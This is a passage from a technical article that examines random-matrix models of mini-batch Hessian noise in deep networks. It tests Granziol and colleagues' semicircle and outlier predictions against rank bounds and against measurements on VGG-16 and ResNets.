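X = (1/B − 1/N) Σ_batch hᵢ − (1/N) Σ_rest hᵢ.

Pick one entry of the matrix and let v be its variance from one example to the next. If the examples are independent, the B examples in the batch contribute (1/B − 1/N)²v each, and the other N − B contribute v/N² each. The total simplifies to

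variance of the entry of X = (1/B − 1/N) v.

This factor falls to zero when the batch is the whole training set. Granziol writes it as 1/b, where b = B/(1 − B/N) is an effective batch size. For a batch of 128 examples from a training set of 50,000, b is 128.3, so the correction matters only when the batch is a sizeable share of the data.

*A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (Granziol and Baskerville, 2020) uses the true Hessian as the reference instead of H_N. The variance is then v/B, which stays above zero even when the batch contains every training example. X also includes the systematic gap that training can create (see the first section), so mean-zero noise is a safe assumption only for held-out data. This restriction isn't needed when the reference is H_N, because the randomness then comes from drawing the batch and X has mean zero however closely the weights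 fit the training set.

If σ² is the average of v over all the entries, the mean squared eigenvalue of X has the expected value

s² = Pσ²/b.

For a semicircle, s is the noise scale, and the spectrum ends at ±2s. The formula for s² holds for a spectrum of any shape, so s is always the typical size of a noise eigenvalue. We can estimate s without storing any matrix, because the squared length of hᵢu, averaged over random unit vectors u, equals the sum of the squared entries of hᵢ divided by P. Granziol used this kind of estimate on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier with 15,291,300 weights, while it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The variance increased during training.

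### The semicircle theorem

Granziol's theorem is that the spectrum of X approaches a semicircle as P and N grow in a fixed proportion. The proof applies a result from Götze, Naumov and Tikhomirov (2012), in *Semicircle Law for a Class of Random Matrices with Dependent Entries*, which does not need the entries to be independent or to have equal variances. Granziol's theorem has three main conditions:

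- **Weak dependence.** For most entries, knowing all the other entries barely changes the expected square.
- **Even variances.** The average variance along a row is nearly the same for nearly every row.
- **Bounded variances.** No row has an average variance above some fixed constant.

Lindeberg's condition, a further technical requirement, excludes matrices whose variance comes mostly from rare, huge entries. Granziol derives it from the assumption that no curvature exceeds some constant L, but the derivation has a gap. The assumption limits the sum of the squared entries of hᵢ to PL², so a typical entry can be no larger than L/√P. A single entry can still be as large as L, which is √P times the typical size, and Lindeberg's condition restricts entries of that relative size.

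The condition of even variances is not a formality either. Götze and colleagues give an example in which the top-left, top-right and bottom-left quarters of a matrix are full of independent Gaussian numbers, while the bottom-right quarter has them only on its diagonal. Half of the rows then have twice the average variance of the other half, and the spectrum is not a semicircle. We can measure the departure with the closed loops of the first section. For independent entries, each of the two families of loops contributes the average of the squared row variances to the mean of λ⁴. The ratio of the mean of λ⁴ to the squared mean of λ² is therefore

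2 × (average of squared row variances) / (average row variance)².

The ratio equals 2 for a semicircle and exceeds 2 whenever the rows differ in variance. In the example it is 2.22. In a network, the rows of X correspond to weights, and there is no particular reason to expect weights in different layers to be equally noisy. At the extreme, a weight that feeds a ReLU unit which is inactive on every example has no variance. If only a tenth of the weights were noisy, all equally so, the ratio would be 20.

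### Nearly Gaussian entries are not enough

Götze and colleagues also require the expected value of each entry to be zero given all the other entries. Granziol does not list this condition among the assumptions, and it is the one that fails most clearly. It is much stronger than having mean zero, and it implies that no two entries are correlated. Granziol infers it from a lemma based on the central limit theorem. Each entry of X is an average over many examples, so it is nearly Gaussian with mean zero. But the lemma describes one entry at a time, and the spectrum depends on how the entries vary together.

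Suppose, for example, that every entry of hᵢ equals the same number zᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then every entry of the batch average is nearly Gaussian, every row has the same variance, and no variance is large. But all the entries are equal, so the matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and the other P − 1 eigenvalues are zero.

Real per-example Hessians are less extreme but have the same difficulty. For VGG-16, X has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ distinct entries. Once the weights and training set are fixed, the choice of 128 images determines all of them. Those images contain 393,216 pixel values in total, so the entries must constrain each other heavily.

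Uncorrelated entries are not enough to guarantee a semicircle either. Let hᵢ = aᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is a vector of P independent random signs. Any two different entries above the diagonal are uncorrelated. But the entries around a loop of length three, in positions (j, k), (k, l) and (l, j), always multiply to 1, whereas a semicircle requires these products to average to zero. When B is much smaller than P, the average of B such matrices has B non-zero eigenvalues of nearly equal size, and the rest are zero. Whether a semicircle appears depends on how many of these matrices we add.

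### How many examples make a semicircle?

Free probability has its own central limit theorem. Suppose that the eigenvectors of the per-example matrices are unrelated, so that free addition applies and the R transforms add. For a matrix whose eigenvalues have mean zero and mean square v, the R transform is

R(G) = vG + k₃G² + k₄G³ + …,

where k₃ is the mean cubed eigenvalue and the later coefficients depend on higher moments. Dividing the matrix by √B changes this to R(G/√B)/√B, and adding B such matrices gives

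vG + k₃G²/√B + k₄G³/B + ….

As B grows, only vG remains, and vG is the R transform of a semicircle.

The argument requires k₃ and k₄ to stay moderate, and in a large network they do not. A per-example Gauss-Newton matrix has at most C non-zero eigenvalues among millions of zeros (C is the number of outputs), so its higher moments are enormous compared with v. To see the effect, let each matrix have r eigenvalues equal to a and P − r zeros. When r is much smaller than P, its R transform is close to (r/P)a/(1 − aG), and B unrelated matrices add up to

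R(G) = ca/(1 − aG), with c = Br/P.

This is the free Poisson law, also called the Marchenko-Pastur law. For r = 1, c is the reciprocal of the ratio q in the first section, with B in place of N. In *Curvature is Key*, Granziol does the same calculation, deriving the Marchenko-Pastur law by adding rank-one matrices that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Expanding R in powers of G gives the coefficients ca, ca², ca³ and so on. The first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment, so the standardised skewness is ca³/(ca²)^(3/2) = 1/√c. A semicircle has zero skewness, so the law approaches it only when c is large. When c is below 1, the sum of the matrices has rank at most Br = cP, and a fraction 1 − c of the eigenvalues is zero. The table gives the position of the non-zero part relative to the mean, in units of the standard deviation. A semicircle runs from −2 to 2 in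 these units.

| c | Skewness | Continuous part of the spectrum | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −1.9 to 2.1 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | none |
| 1 | 1 | −1 to 3 | none |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 75% |
| 0.00084 | 34.6 | 32.6 to 36.6 | 99.92% |

The last row is the Gauss-Newton part of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, with B = 128, r = 100 and P = 15.3 million. If the per-example matrices were unrelated, 12,800 eigenvalues would form a small clump far from the other 15 million, which would all be equal. The largest noise eigenvalue would be about 37s, whereas a semicircle with the same s would put it at 2s. Reaching c = 1 would take about 153,000 examples, three times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. A spectrum close to a semicircle, at c = 100, would take 15 million.

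Even these figures overstate how close the spectrum is to a semicircle, because they assume that each example's 100 eigenvalues are equal. If they are unequal, the skewness formula holds with r replaced by an effective rank, (Σλ²)³/(Σλ³)². If one eigenvalue is ten times as large as each of the other 99, the effective rank is 6.5. The same correction matters for language models, where every predicted token adds a matrix with up to one eigenvalue per vocabulary item. For a batch of a million tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten billion weights, c is 5 if each token's rank is taken to be 50,000, but would be 0.001 if the effective rank were 10.

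### Flat on average means flat for every example

The Gauss-Newton part conflicts with the additive-noise model in a second way, which does not depend on free probability. The model combines a low-rank H_N with noise in all P directions, which is impossible for averages of positive semi-definite matrices.

Let G_N be the average of N positive semi-definite matrices Gᵢ, and let u be a direction in which G_N has no curvature, so that uᵀG_Nu = 0. This is the average of the N numbers uᵀGᵢu, none of which is negative, so all of them are zero. Each Gᵢ can be written as MᵢᵀMᵢ, so uᵀGᵢu is the squared length of Mᵢu. Since that length is zero, Gᵢu = 0 for every example. The average over any batch therefore also maps u to zero, and so does the fluctuation matrix. Since the fluctuation matrix is symmetric, its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues all lie in the space where G_N has curvature, so its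 rank is at most that of G_N.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, N(C − 1) is 4.95 million, so at least two thirds of the 15.3 million directions have no Gauss-Newton curvature or noise for any batch from the training set. A lower-rank signal confines the noise to fewer directions. If the noise is confined to 1% of the directions, its mean squared eigenvalue there is 100 times s², and a semicircle restricted to those directions would be ten times as wide as the model predicts.

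Granziol needs the low-rank assumption to calculate how the noise affects the outliers, and suggests that the assumption could be weakened if most of the spectrum of H_N were freely independent of the noise. This doesn't help with the Gauss-Newton part, because freely independent matrices have eigenvectors that are randomly oriented relative to each other. The noise would therefore have components in the flat directions of G_N, where the proof rules it out.

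### Can the residual matrix supply the missing noise?

The residual matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so the proof does not cover it. If one example's loss curves up along u and another's curves down by the same amount, their average is flat, but a batch containing only one of them is not. Sagun and colleagues expected the residual to behave this way, with large terms that cancel across examples. The residual could therefore be small in H_N and still noisy in H_B.

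The maximum rank of this noise depends on the architecture. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, d inputs, M hidden units and C outputs has P = M(d + C) weights. Each output depends on products of a weight into a hidden unit and a weight out of the same unit, so only such pairs of weights have non-zero second derivatives. The residual matrix therefore splits into one block per hidden unit, and each block is zero except for a C × d matrix and its transpose. With fewer outputs than inputs, each block has rank at most 2C. The difference between two residual matrices has the same form, so the residual noise has rank at most 2CM, whatever the batch size. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and ten classes, this bound is 2.5% of the P directions.

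If the units are linear instead of ReLU, we can write down the whole spectrum. All the blocks are then the same, and with 1,000 hidden units the residual noise has at most 20 distinct non-zero eigenvalues, each repeated 1,000 times. The entries that can vary are averages over the batch and are nearly Gaussian for large batches, but the spectrum is a set of isolated points.

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) bounds the rank of the residual matrix in deep linear networks. For a single example, the bound reduces to 2M + 2 − L, where M is now the total number of hidden units and L is the number of weight layers. The bound also applies to ReLU networks, because a ReLU network acts on any one example as a linear network without its inactive units. A deep network whose layers all have width n has about n² weights and n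 hidden units per layer, so the ratio c for the residual part is at most about 2B/n. With a width of 1,000 and a batch of 128, c is at most about 0.26, and the batch residual contributes no curvature in at least about three quarters of the directions.

Positive and negative eigenvalues can balance in the residual, so its skewness may be zero even when c is small. The fourth moment still distinguishes its spectrum from a semicircle. For a sum of unrelated matrices whose non-zero eigenvalues are a and −a in equal numbers, the ratio of the mean of λ⁴ to the squared mean of λ² is 2 + 1/c. At c = 0.26 the ratio is nearly 6, compared with 2 for a semicircle. Getting within 1% of 2 would require c = 50, or 25,000 examples at this width. This estimate assumes unrelated per-example matrices, but those in the one-hidden-layer network are related, since the rank stops growing at 2CM however many examples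 we add.

The residual also shrinks as the network fits its data. Singh and colleagues note that for deep linear networks with a squared loss, the average residual matrix vanishes once the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the inputs. The residual noise lasts longer, because errors and inputs can still be correlated by chance within a batch until the errors are zero on every example. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly has little residual noise, and what remains of X is mostly Gauss-Newton noise.

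### Is the empirical Hessian really of low rank?

Granziol supports the low-rank assumption with a bound and with measurements. The bound comes from writing each output as a sum over paths through the network, much as the spin-glass derivation does, and counting the rank that the products of weights contribute. The result is

rank ≤ 4C(number of hidden units + number of inputs).

For VGG-16 with ten classes, Granziol counts 13,416 units and gets a rank of at most 577,600 out of 16 million, so at least 96% of the eigenvalues are zero.

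This bound is weaker than it looks, because it grows with the number of classes and the measurements use CIFAR-100, which has 100. With the same unit count, the bound becomes 5.8 million out of 15.3 million, which guarantees only that 62% of the eigenvalues are zero. With 1,000 classes, it exceeds the number of weights. The unit count is also too low. It adds the 4,224 channels in VGG-16's convolutional layers to the 9,192 units in the fully connected layers of the ImageNet version. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one channel in the first layer stands for 1,024 units. More fundamentally, the derivation sums over all paths for every example, but different examples activate different paths in a ReLU network, so the rank of a sum over many examples can be much higher.

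For linear networks, where every path is always active, a bound of this kind does hold. Singh and colleagues found that the rank of the whole Hessian at random initial weights is

2qM − Lq² + q(d + C),

where q is the smallest layer width, including the input and output. They proved an upper bound slightly above this, and the formula matched the exact rank in all the linear networks they tested. They computed full Hessians in double precision, on images reduced to 64 inputs. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, the formula gives a rank of 47,640 out of 1,794,000 weights, or 2.7%. The Gauss-Newton part alone has rank 7,840. But the noise in such a network is equally restricted. The residual matrix is proportional to the average product of errors and inputs, so the difference between a batch residual and the empirical one obeys the same rank bound.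 Together with the Gauss-Newton noise, it reaches at most 2.7% of the directions. The linear case supports the low-rank signal and rules out the full-rank noise.

In nonlinear networks, Singh and colleagues found many Hessian eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002% using only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula allows. On the exact rank, they could prove only that a minimum has at least one flat direction per hidden unit, for one hidden layer of ReLU units that are each active on some examples. That is one direction in 794 at MNIST's dimensions. So for nonlinear networks, the evidence for approximately low rank is much stronger than the evidence for exactly low rank.

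Measurements on larger networks support the same conclusion. Granziol ran 100 Lanczos steps on VGG-16 and on PreResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network, at intervals during training on CIFAR-100, and used the mass of the Ritz value closest to zero to estimate the share of eigenvalues that are zero. For VGG-16, this share was roughly 99.4% to 99.8% for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 99.9% for the Hessian. For PreResNet-110, it was between about 94% and 99%, depending on the matrix and on whether batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics) was in training or evaluation mode.

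For the Hessian, the mass near zero sometimes split between two Ritz values, and the share of the one nearest zero fell as low as 60% to 70%. Granziol therefore merged the two values nearest zero for the Hessian but not for the Gauss-Newton matrix. This difference may explain why the Hessian of VGG-16 appears to have a lower rank than the Gauss-Newton matrix, even though the Hessian contains an additional term.

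A heavy Ritz value at zero cannot distinguish exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones, as with the language-model spectra in the first section. A narrow semicircle centred on zero could also produce it. The Gauss-Newton measurement is more informative because that matrix has no negative eigenvalues to cancel the positive ones. In VGG-16, its heavy Ritz value stayed within about 10⁻⁶ of zero, close to the limit of the hardware's precision, so nearly all of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues must be tiny.

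### What approximate low rank allows

If the flat directions are only nearly flat, the proof about Gauss-Newton noise no longer forces the noise there to be zero, but it still limits it. Adding the remaining training examples to a batch can only increase a sum of positive semi-definite matrices. For every direction u, therefore,

0 ≤ uᵀG_Bu ≤ (N/B) uᵀG_Nu.

With 50,000 examples and a batch of 128, the batch curvature can be up to 391 times the average curvature over all examples, so noise can dominate the signal in a nearly flat direction, as the additive-noise model requires. But the batch curvature in any fixed set of directions has the same expected total as the average curvature. If the Gauss-Newton curvature over the flat directions averages 10⁻⁶, it also averages 10⁻⁶ in a typical batch.

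These constraints limit the shape of the noise as well as its size. Within the flat directions, the batch curvatures have mean m and cannot be negative. A semicircle centred on m therefore cannot extend below zero, so its noise scale is at most m/2. Stronger noise must be skewed, with many values near zero and a few large ones, like the free Poisson law at small c. Approximate low rank thus allows a bulk dominated by noise, but the bulk of the Gauss-Newton part cannot be a wide semicircle around zero.

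Granziol also proposes a multiplicative model for the Gauss-Newton matrix, partly because semicircle noise would give that matrix negative eigenvalues, which it cannot have. In this model, the average matrix is JJᵀ and the batch matrix is JEEᵀJᵀ, where E is a random matrix. A direction with no curvature on average therefore has none in any batch, as the proof requires. The multiplicative model also matched the largest batch eigenvalues of VGG-16 better than the additive one. However, Granziol derives a formula from the model by assuming that the average matrix is the identity except for a few larger eigenvalues, so the signal no longer has low rank.

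## How does sampling noise change the large eigenvalues and their directions?

On average, the largest curvature measured on a batch is too high, whatever the noise looks like. Let u be the top eigenvector of the reference Hessian and L its eigenvalue. The curvature along u varies between batches but averages L. The top eigenvalue of the batch Hessian is the highest curvature in any direction, so it is never below the curvature along u, and its average is at least L. A similar argument applies to the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. Larger outliers in smaller batches are therefore not evidence for random-matrix theory, which has to predict how much larger they are and how far their eigenvectors turn.

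### An outlier in semicircle noise

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, answered both questions for a fixed low-rank matrix plus random noise whose eigenvectors are unrelated to it. With one outlier, the reference is Luuᵀ and the batch Hessian is Luuᵀ + X. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let v be an eigenvector of the batch Hessian, of length one, with an eigenvalue z outside the spectrum of X. Then (Luuᵀ + X)v = zv, which rearranges to v = L(uᵀv)(z − X)⁻¹u.
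2. Multiply both sides by uᵀ and cancel uᵀv. This leaves uᵀ(z − X)⁻¹u = 1/L.
3. The left side is an average of 1/(z − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of X, weighted by the squared overlaps between u and the eigenvectors of X. Because those eigenvectors are unrelated to u, every weight is close to 1/P. The average is therefore the Stieltjes transform G(z) of the noise, and the outlier sits where G(z) = 1/L.
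4. For a semicircle, z = 1/G + s²G. Setting G = 1/L gives z = L + s²/L.

The equation G(z) = 1/L has a solution outside the bulk only if L > s, because G(z) rises from 0 to 1/s as z decreases from infinity to the edge of the semicircle at 2s. Below this outlier threshold, the top eigenvalue of the batch Hessian is at 2s, whatever L is. Mathematicians call the change at L = s the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition.

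The same steps give the direction. By step 1, v is proportional to (z − X)⁻¹u, and rescaling to length one gives a squared overlap of G²/(−G′), where G′ is the slope of G at z. For a semicircle,

overlap = 1 − s²/L² when L > s, and 0 otherwise.

When there are several outliers, each follows the rule separately, and negative outliers follow it with the signs reversed. The batch eigenvector of one outlier has vanishing overlap with the reference eigenvectors of the others.

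*Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, 2020), the journal version of *Curvature is Key*, applies the rule to batch Hessians with s² = Pσ²/b, assuming that the empirical Hessian has low rank. Its theorem on overlaps correctly puts the threshold at s, but the lemma used to derive the theorem puts it at 2s. The overlap is already 0.75 at L = 2s, so the lemma's threshold would make the overlap jump from zero to 0.75 at that point.

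The table gives three examples, first at s = 1 and then with a batch four times as large, which halves s if the batch is a small part of the data.

| Reference eigenvalue L | Position at s = 1 (edge at 2) | Overlap at s = 1 | Position at s = 0.5 (edge at 1) | Overlap at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 3.08 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | hidden in the bulk | 0 | 1.11 | 0.61 |

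In the smaller batch, the eigenvalue of 1.2 appears at 2.03, barely outside the bulk, and its eigenvector is mostly noise. The eigenvalue of 0.8 does not show up until the batch grows. The excess s²/L falls as one over the batch size, whereas the edge of the bulk falls more slowly, as one over the square root of the batch size. Granziol and colleagues base different learning-rate rules on these two rates.

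### How large can the error be?

A visible outlier is too large by a factor of 1 + (s/L)². Since L exceeds s, this factor is always below two. Someone who knows s can also undo the error, because solving λ = L + s²/L for L gives

L = (λ + √(λ² − 4s²))/2.

For a batch eigenvalue of λ = 3.33 at s = 1, this gives 3. Granziol and colleagues suggest a procedure like this for estimating the full dataset's largest eigenvalue from a subset, with less computation.

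The factor of two applies to eigenvalues. An optimiser that follows a batch eigenvector v can be much further off, because the reference curvature along v is lower than L. In the low-rank model it is L times the overlap, or L − s²/L. The batch curvature along v is L + s²/L, so the ratio between them is

(L² + s²)/(L² − s²).

At s = 1, this is 1.25 for L = 3 and 5.5 for L = 1.2, and it grows without limit as L approaches the threshold.

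### Noise without negative eigenvalues

To avoid giving the Gauss-Newton matrix negative eigenvalues, Granziol and colleagues add random noise to the matrix of output derivatives whose product with its own transpose gives the Gauss-Newton matrix. Ignoring the cross terms, the batch matrix is then the reference plus a second positive semi-definite matrix, which follows a Marchenko-Pastur law with variance σ² and q = P/B. (They use b in place of B.)

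Steps 1 to 3 above work for any noise spectrum. With the R transform σ²/(1 − qσ²G) of the Marchenko-Pastur law, the outlier is at

z = L + σ²L/(L − qσ²).

Outside the bulk G falls as z rises, so a larger L must always give a larger z. The formula has this property only while its slope, 1 − qσ⁴/(L − qσ²)², is positive. The slope reaches zero at

L = σ²(q + √q),

which is therefore the threshold. Inserting this value into the formula gives z = σ²(1 + √q)², the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law, as it should. The overlap is 1 − qσ⁴/(L − qσ²)², and it also reaches zero at the threshold.

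Theorem 7 of Granziol and colleagues gives the same formula for z, arranged differently, but it puts the threshold at σ²(1 + q) and the edge at 2σ²(1 + q). These values are both correct only when q = 1.

| q | Threshold, derived | Threshold, printed | Edge, derived | Edge, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75σ² | 1.25σ² | 2.25σ² | 2.5σ² |
| 1 | 2σ² | 2σ² | 4σ² | 4σ² |
| 4 | 6σ² | 5σ² | 9σ² | 10σ² |
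| 100 | 110σ² | 101σ² | 121σ² | 202σ² |

The printed rule excludes some outliers that should be visible when q is below 1. When q is above 1, it includes a range where the formula's batch eigenvalue falls as L rises. At q = 4 and σ = 1, for example, raising L from 5 to 6 would lower the batch eigenvalue from 10 to 9. Deep networks have far more weights than a batch has examples, so q is large, and the printed edge is then nearly twice the correct one.

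The inflation z/L is 1 + σ²/(L − qσ²). It is largest at the threshold, where it equals 1 + 1/√q. For VGG-16, with 15.3 million weights and a batch of 128, q is about 119,000, so the inflation in this model is at most 0.3%. The inflation is small because the noise has only 128 non-zero eigenvalues, and 128 random directions among 15.3 million are almost orthogonal to u. The noise can make u hard to identify by producing larger eigenvalues, but it can hardly change the eigenvalue of u.

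### An unbiased version

This model also gets the average wrong. Over many batches, the batch Gauss-Newton matrix averages to the empirical one exactly, but in the model it averages to the empirical matrix plus σ² in every direction. A second result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, for sample covariance matrices, avoids this problem. Let the reference have curvature σ² in every direction except u, where it has L. Each example contributes the outer product of a Gaussian vector with this covariance, so the average over batches is right. The batch outlier is then at

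L(1 + qσ²/(L − σ²)) if L > σ²(1 + √q),

and the edge is again at σ²(1 + √q)². The inflation can now reach 1 + √q, which is 346 for the VGG-16 example instead of 1.003.

When L is far above the threshold and q is large, the increase is close to qσ² = Pσ²/B, the total curvature of the bulk divided by the batch size. Every strong outlier therefore rises by about the same amount. At a batch size of 128, a total bulk curvature of about 13 times the top eigenvalue is enough to raise that eigenvalue by 10%. This holds even if the curvature is spread unevenly over the bulk directions, as long as they are all much flatter than u.

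For strong outliers, the overlap in this model is close to L divided by the batch eigenvalue. The batch eigenvalue therefore exceeds the reference curvature along the batch eigenvector by about the square of the ratio between the batch eigenvalue and L. If the batch eigenvalue is three times L, it is about nine times the reference curvature in that direction.

In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024), Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and computed the top 100 eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small weight-decay term on batches of 512 images. The curvature along these eigenvectors was roughly ten times as large on the same batch as on the whole training set, while other batches gave values close to those for the whole set. They describe this as regression to the mean, because a direction chosen for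 being extreme on one sample is less extreme on another. The bias also appeared with the Hessian, and was smaller with batches of 2,048.

In the semicircle model, a ratio of ten requires L = 1.11s, which puts the batch eigenvalue within 1% of the edge. All 100 eigenvalues would then have to be nearly equal, but the top eigenvalues of trained classifiers are not. In the sample-covariance model, a ratio of ten requires an inflation of 3.2, which is possible far from the threshold. Making the batches four times as large would reduce the ratio for the same outlier to about 2.4.

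### Arbitrary noise

The general model in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* is

batch Hessian = true Hessian + κ(B)X,

where κ falls as the batch size B grows. X can have almost any spectrum with finite edges, but this spectrum must keep its shape as B changes. The true Hessian has a fixed number of outliers, and nearly all of its other eigenvalues are zero.

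The main assumption is that each eigenvector of X is spread evenly over all directions, so that P times its squared overlap with any fixed direction behaves like the square of a standard Gaussian number. This property is called quantum unique ergodicity. Mathematicians have proved it for Wigner matrices whose entries can have somewhat unequal variances, and the paper conjectures that it holds much more widely. It cannot hold exactly for the Gauss-Newton part of a network's Hessian, because the noise in that part has no component in the flat directions of the reference (see the previous section).

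Under these assumptions, a true eigenvalue L appears at

L + κR(κG₀(L)),

where R is the R transform of X and G₀(L) is the average of 1/(L − ξ) over the bulk eigenvalues ξ of the true Hessian. For semicircle noise with scale s, this is L + s²G₀(L). It reduces to the earlier rule when every ξ is zero, and changes little when a few are not. At L = 3 and s = 1, moving a tenth of the bulk eigenvalues from 0 to 1 shifts the outlier from 3.33 to 3.35.

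The noise spectrum also determines whether a threshold exists. A reference eigenvalue L produces an outlier when L > 1/G(edge), where G is computed from the noise spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if the noise density falls to zero as a power of the distance from the edge, as a semicircle does, G is finite at the edge and the threshold is positive. If the density stays above zero right up to the edge, G is infinite there and any positive reference eigenvalue produces an outlier. If the density falls to zero faster than linearly, the overlap is already positive when the outlier leaves the bulk.

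For large L, the formula expands into a form suitable for fitting to data:

batch outlier ≈ L + α/B^υ + (β/B^(2υ))(1/L + γ/L²).

Here α comes from the mean of the noise eigenvalues, β from their variance, and γ from the bulk of the true Hessian. If the noise eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution, α = 0. Averaging independent examples should give υ = 1/2.

### VGG-16 at one batch size

Granziol and colleagues tested the semicircle and positive-noise rules on VGG-16, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. They estimated the variance of the Hessian as in the previous section, using the squared lengths of hᵢv for a random unit vector v and subtracting a term for the average Hessian. The variance grew slowly at first, rose very rapidly from epoch 161 as the learning rate fell, and declined from epoch 270, while the learning rate stayed at its final low value.

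One experiment tested the two rules by using the top eigenvalue on all the training data and the estimated variance to predict the average top eigenvalue over ten batches of 128 images. The batch eigenvalues became substantially larger than the full-data ones late in training, and both predictions followed the increase. Both stayed within one standard deviation of the measured average, and the positive-noise rule fitted better. Training with K-FAC, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature, gave similar results.

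However, the standard deviation was large, so staying within it is a weak test. Granziol and colleagues attribute the scatter to the finite batch, citing an error that shrinks as B^(−1/4), or about 30% at B = 128. But the theorem they cite is about the spectral density of a Wigner matrix, and its error depends on the dimension of the matrix, not the batch size. With P = 15.3 million, P^(−1/4) is 1.6%. In the semicircle model, the batch curvature along u should also vary by only about s√(2/P), which is less than a thousandth of s. Ten batches should therefore have almost identical top eigenvalues, so the observed scatter is evidence against the model.

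The size of the predicted increase is also puzzling. By the previous section's bound on batch curvature, applied to a batch of one, no example's Gauss-Newton matrix can have an eigenvalue above NL, where L is the top eigenvalue of the average. The squared entries of that example's matrix therefore sum to at most NL times its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). Averaging over the examples and dividing by Pb gives

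(s/L)² ≤ (N/(Pb)) × (T/L),

where T is the trace of the average matrix. For VGG-16 at this batch size, N/(Pb) is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the semicircle rule, an increase of 10% then needs a total curvature T of about 4,400 times the top eigenvalue, which is implausible for a network with roughly a hundred outliers of decreasing size. Yet Granziol and colleagues saw the same increase in the Gauss-Newton matrix as in the Hessian.

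The positive-noise rule has a similar problem, because its correct form inflates a visible outlier by at most 0.3%. A better fit must have come from the range below the correct threshold, where the rule no longer describes an outlier, or from a different scaling of the variance. The paper does not explain how to convert the estimated quantity into the variance of a single entry, so the match may depend on that step.

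A more likely explanation for the measured increase is that the noise is much stronger along the outlier directions than in other directions. When the noise is small compared with L, ordinary perturbation theory gives an expected increase of about 1/L times the mean squared length of the part of Xu perpendicular to u. The semicircle rule replaces this mean squared length with s², its average over all P directions. This replacement is safe only if u is a typical direction, but u is the direction in which the examples have the most curvature. In the sample-covariance model, the mean squared length is proportional to L, so that model can produce large increases with an ordinary amount of total curvature. The squared length of hᵢu is as easy to compute as that of hᵢv, so the same method can test this explanation.

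### Five outliers across many batch sizes

Testing the predicted dependence on B requires more than one batch size. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* reports such a test, using the top five eigenvalues at a range of batch sizes, with ten random batches at each size. The networks were VGG-16 and a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100, measured every 25 epochs, and a small fully connected network on MNIST, measured every epoch.

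The fits are flexible because each epoch has its own five values of L, its own α, β and γ, and an exponent υ chosen from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. The values of L are also fitted to the batch data, not measured on the full dataset. A good fit therefore confirms the shape of the curves, but the model could still be wrong about the eigenvalues that the batches are supposed to estimate.

Even so, the results are mixed:

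| Network | At initialisation | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | excellent | reasonable | good |
| VGG-16 | excellent | reasonable until about epoch 225 | almost complete failure |
| Fully connected network | excellent | poor from the first epoch | poor |

The paper suggests that the fits are best for residual networks because their loss surfaces are smoother, and that the MNIST network may be too small for a theory of large matrices. For VGG-16, the noise may also have grown too large for the fitted form, which keeps only the first terms of an expansion that assumes the outliers are large compared with the noise. The fits began to fail while the learning rate was falling, the phase in which Granziol and colleagues saw the Hessian variance increase sharply on the same architecture with the same schedule.

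The best exponent was generally not 1/2, and for the residual network it changed during training. The typical size of the noise must fall as 1/√B for independent examples, so a different exponent suggests that the shape of the noise spectrum changes with the batch size, contrary to the model. For example, the free Poisson law from the previous section becomes less skewed as the batch grows.

The coefficient α began near zero and grew during training. It cannot be the mean of the noise, since sampling does not change the average trace of the Hessian. But the sample-covariance rule does give a shift of the same size for all strong outliers, with an exponent of 1, just outside the range that the fits allowed. The good fits at initialisation, where α is small, are the best evidence for the semicircle rule in these data.

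### How far do the eigenvectors turn?

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, measured directions as well as eigenvalues for a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They estimated the top nine eigenvectors on 64, 128 and 256 images and used principal angles to compare each set of eigenvectors with the set from 512 images. These angles are all zero when two sets of vectors span the same space and 90° when the spaces are perpendicular. The mean angle was 24.2° at 128 images and 14.3° at 256.

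The smaller samples were subsets of the 512 images, so the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n − 1/512 instead of 1/n. For 64, 128 and 256 images, the variances are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1. In the semicircle model, the sine of the angle for each outlier is s/L, so the sines should be in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1. The table's predictions for 64 and 128 images use this ratio and the measured mean angle at 256 images. They are approximate because each mean combines several angles.

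| Eigenvectors compared | 256 images, measured | 128 images, predicted | 128 images, measured | 64 images, predicted | 64 images, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 18.3° | 32.9° | 23.1° | 56.2° | 33.0° |
| Top 6 | 12.7° | 22.4° | 20.6° | 35.6° | 38.7° |
| Top 9 | 14.3° | 25.3° | 24.2° | 40.8° | 34.7° |

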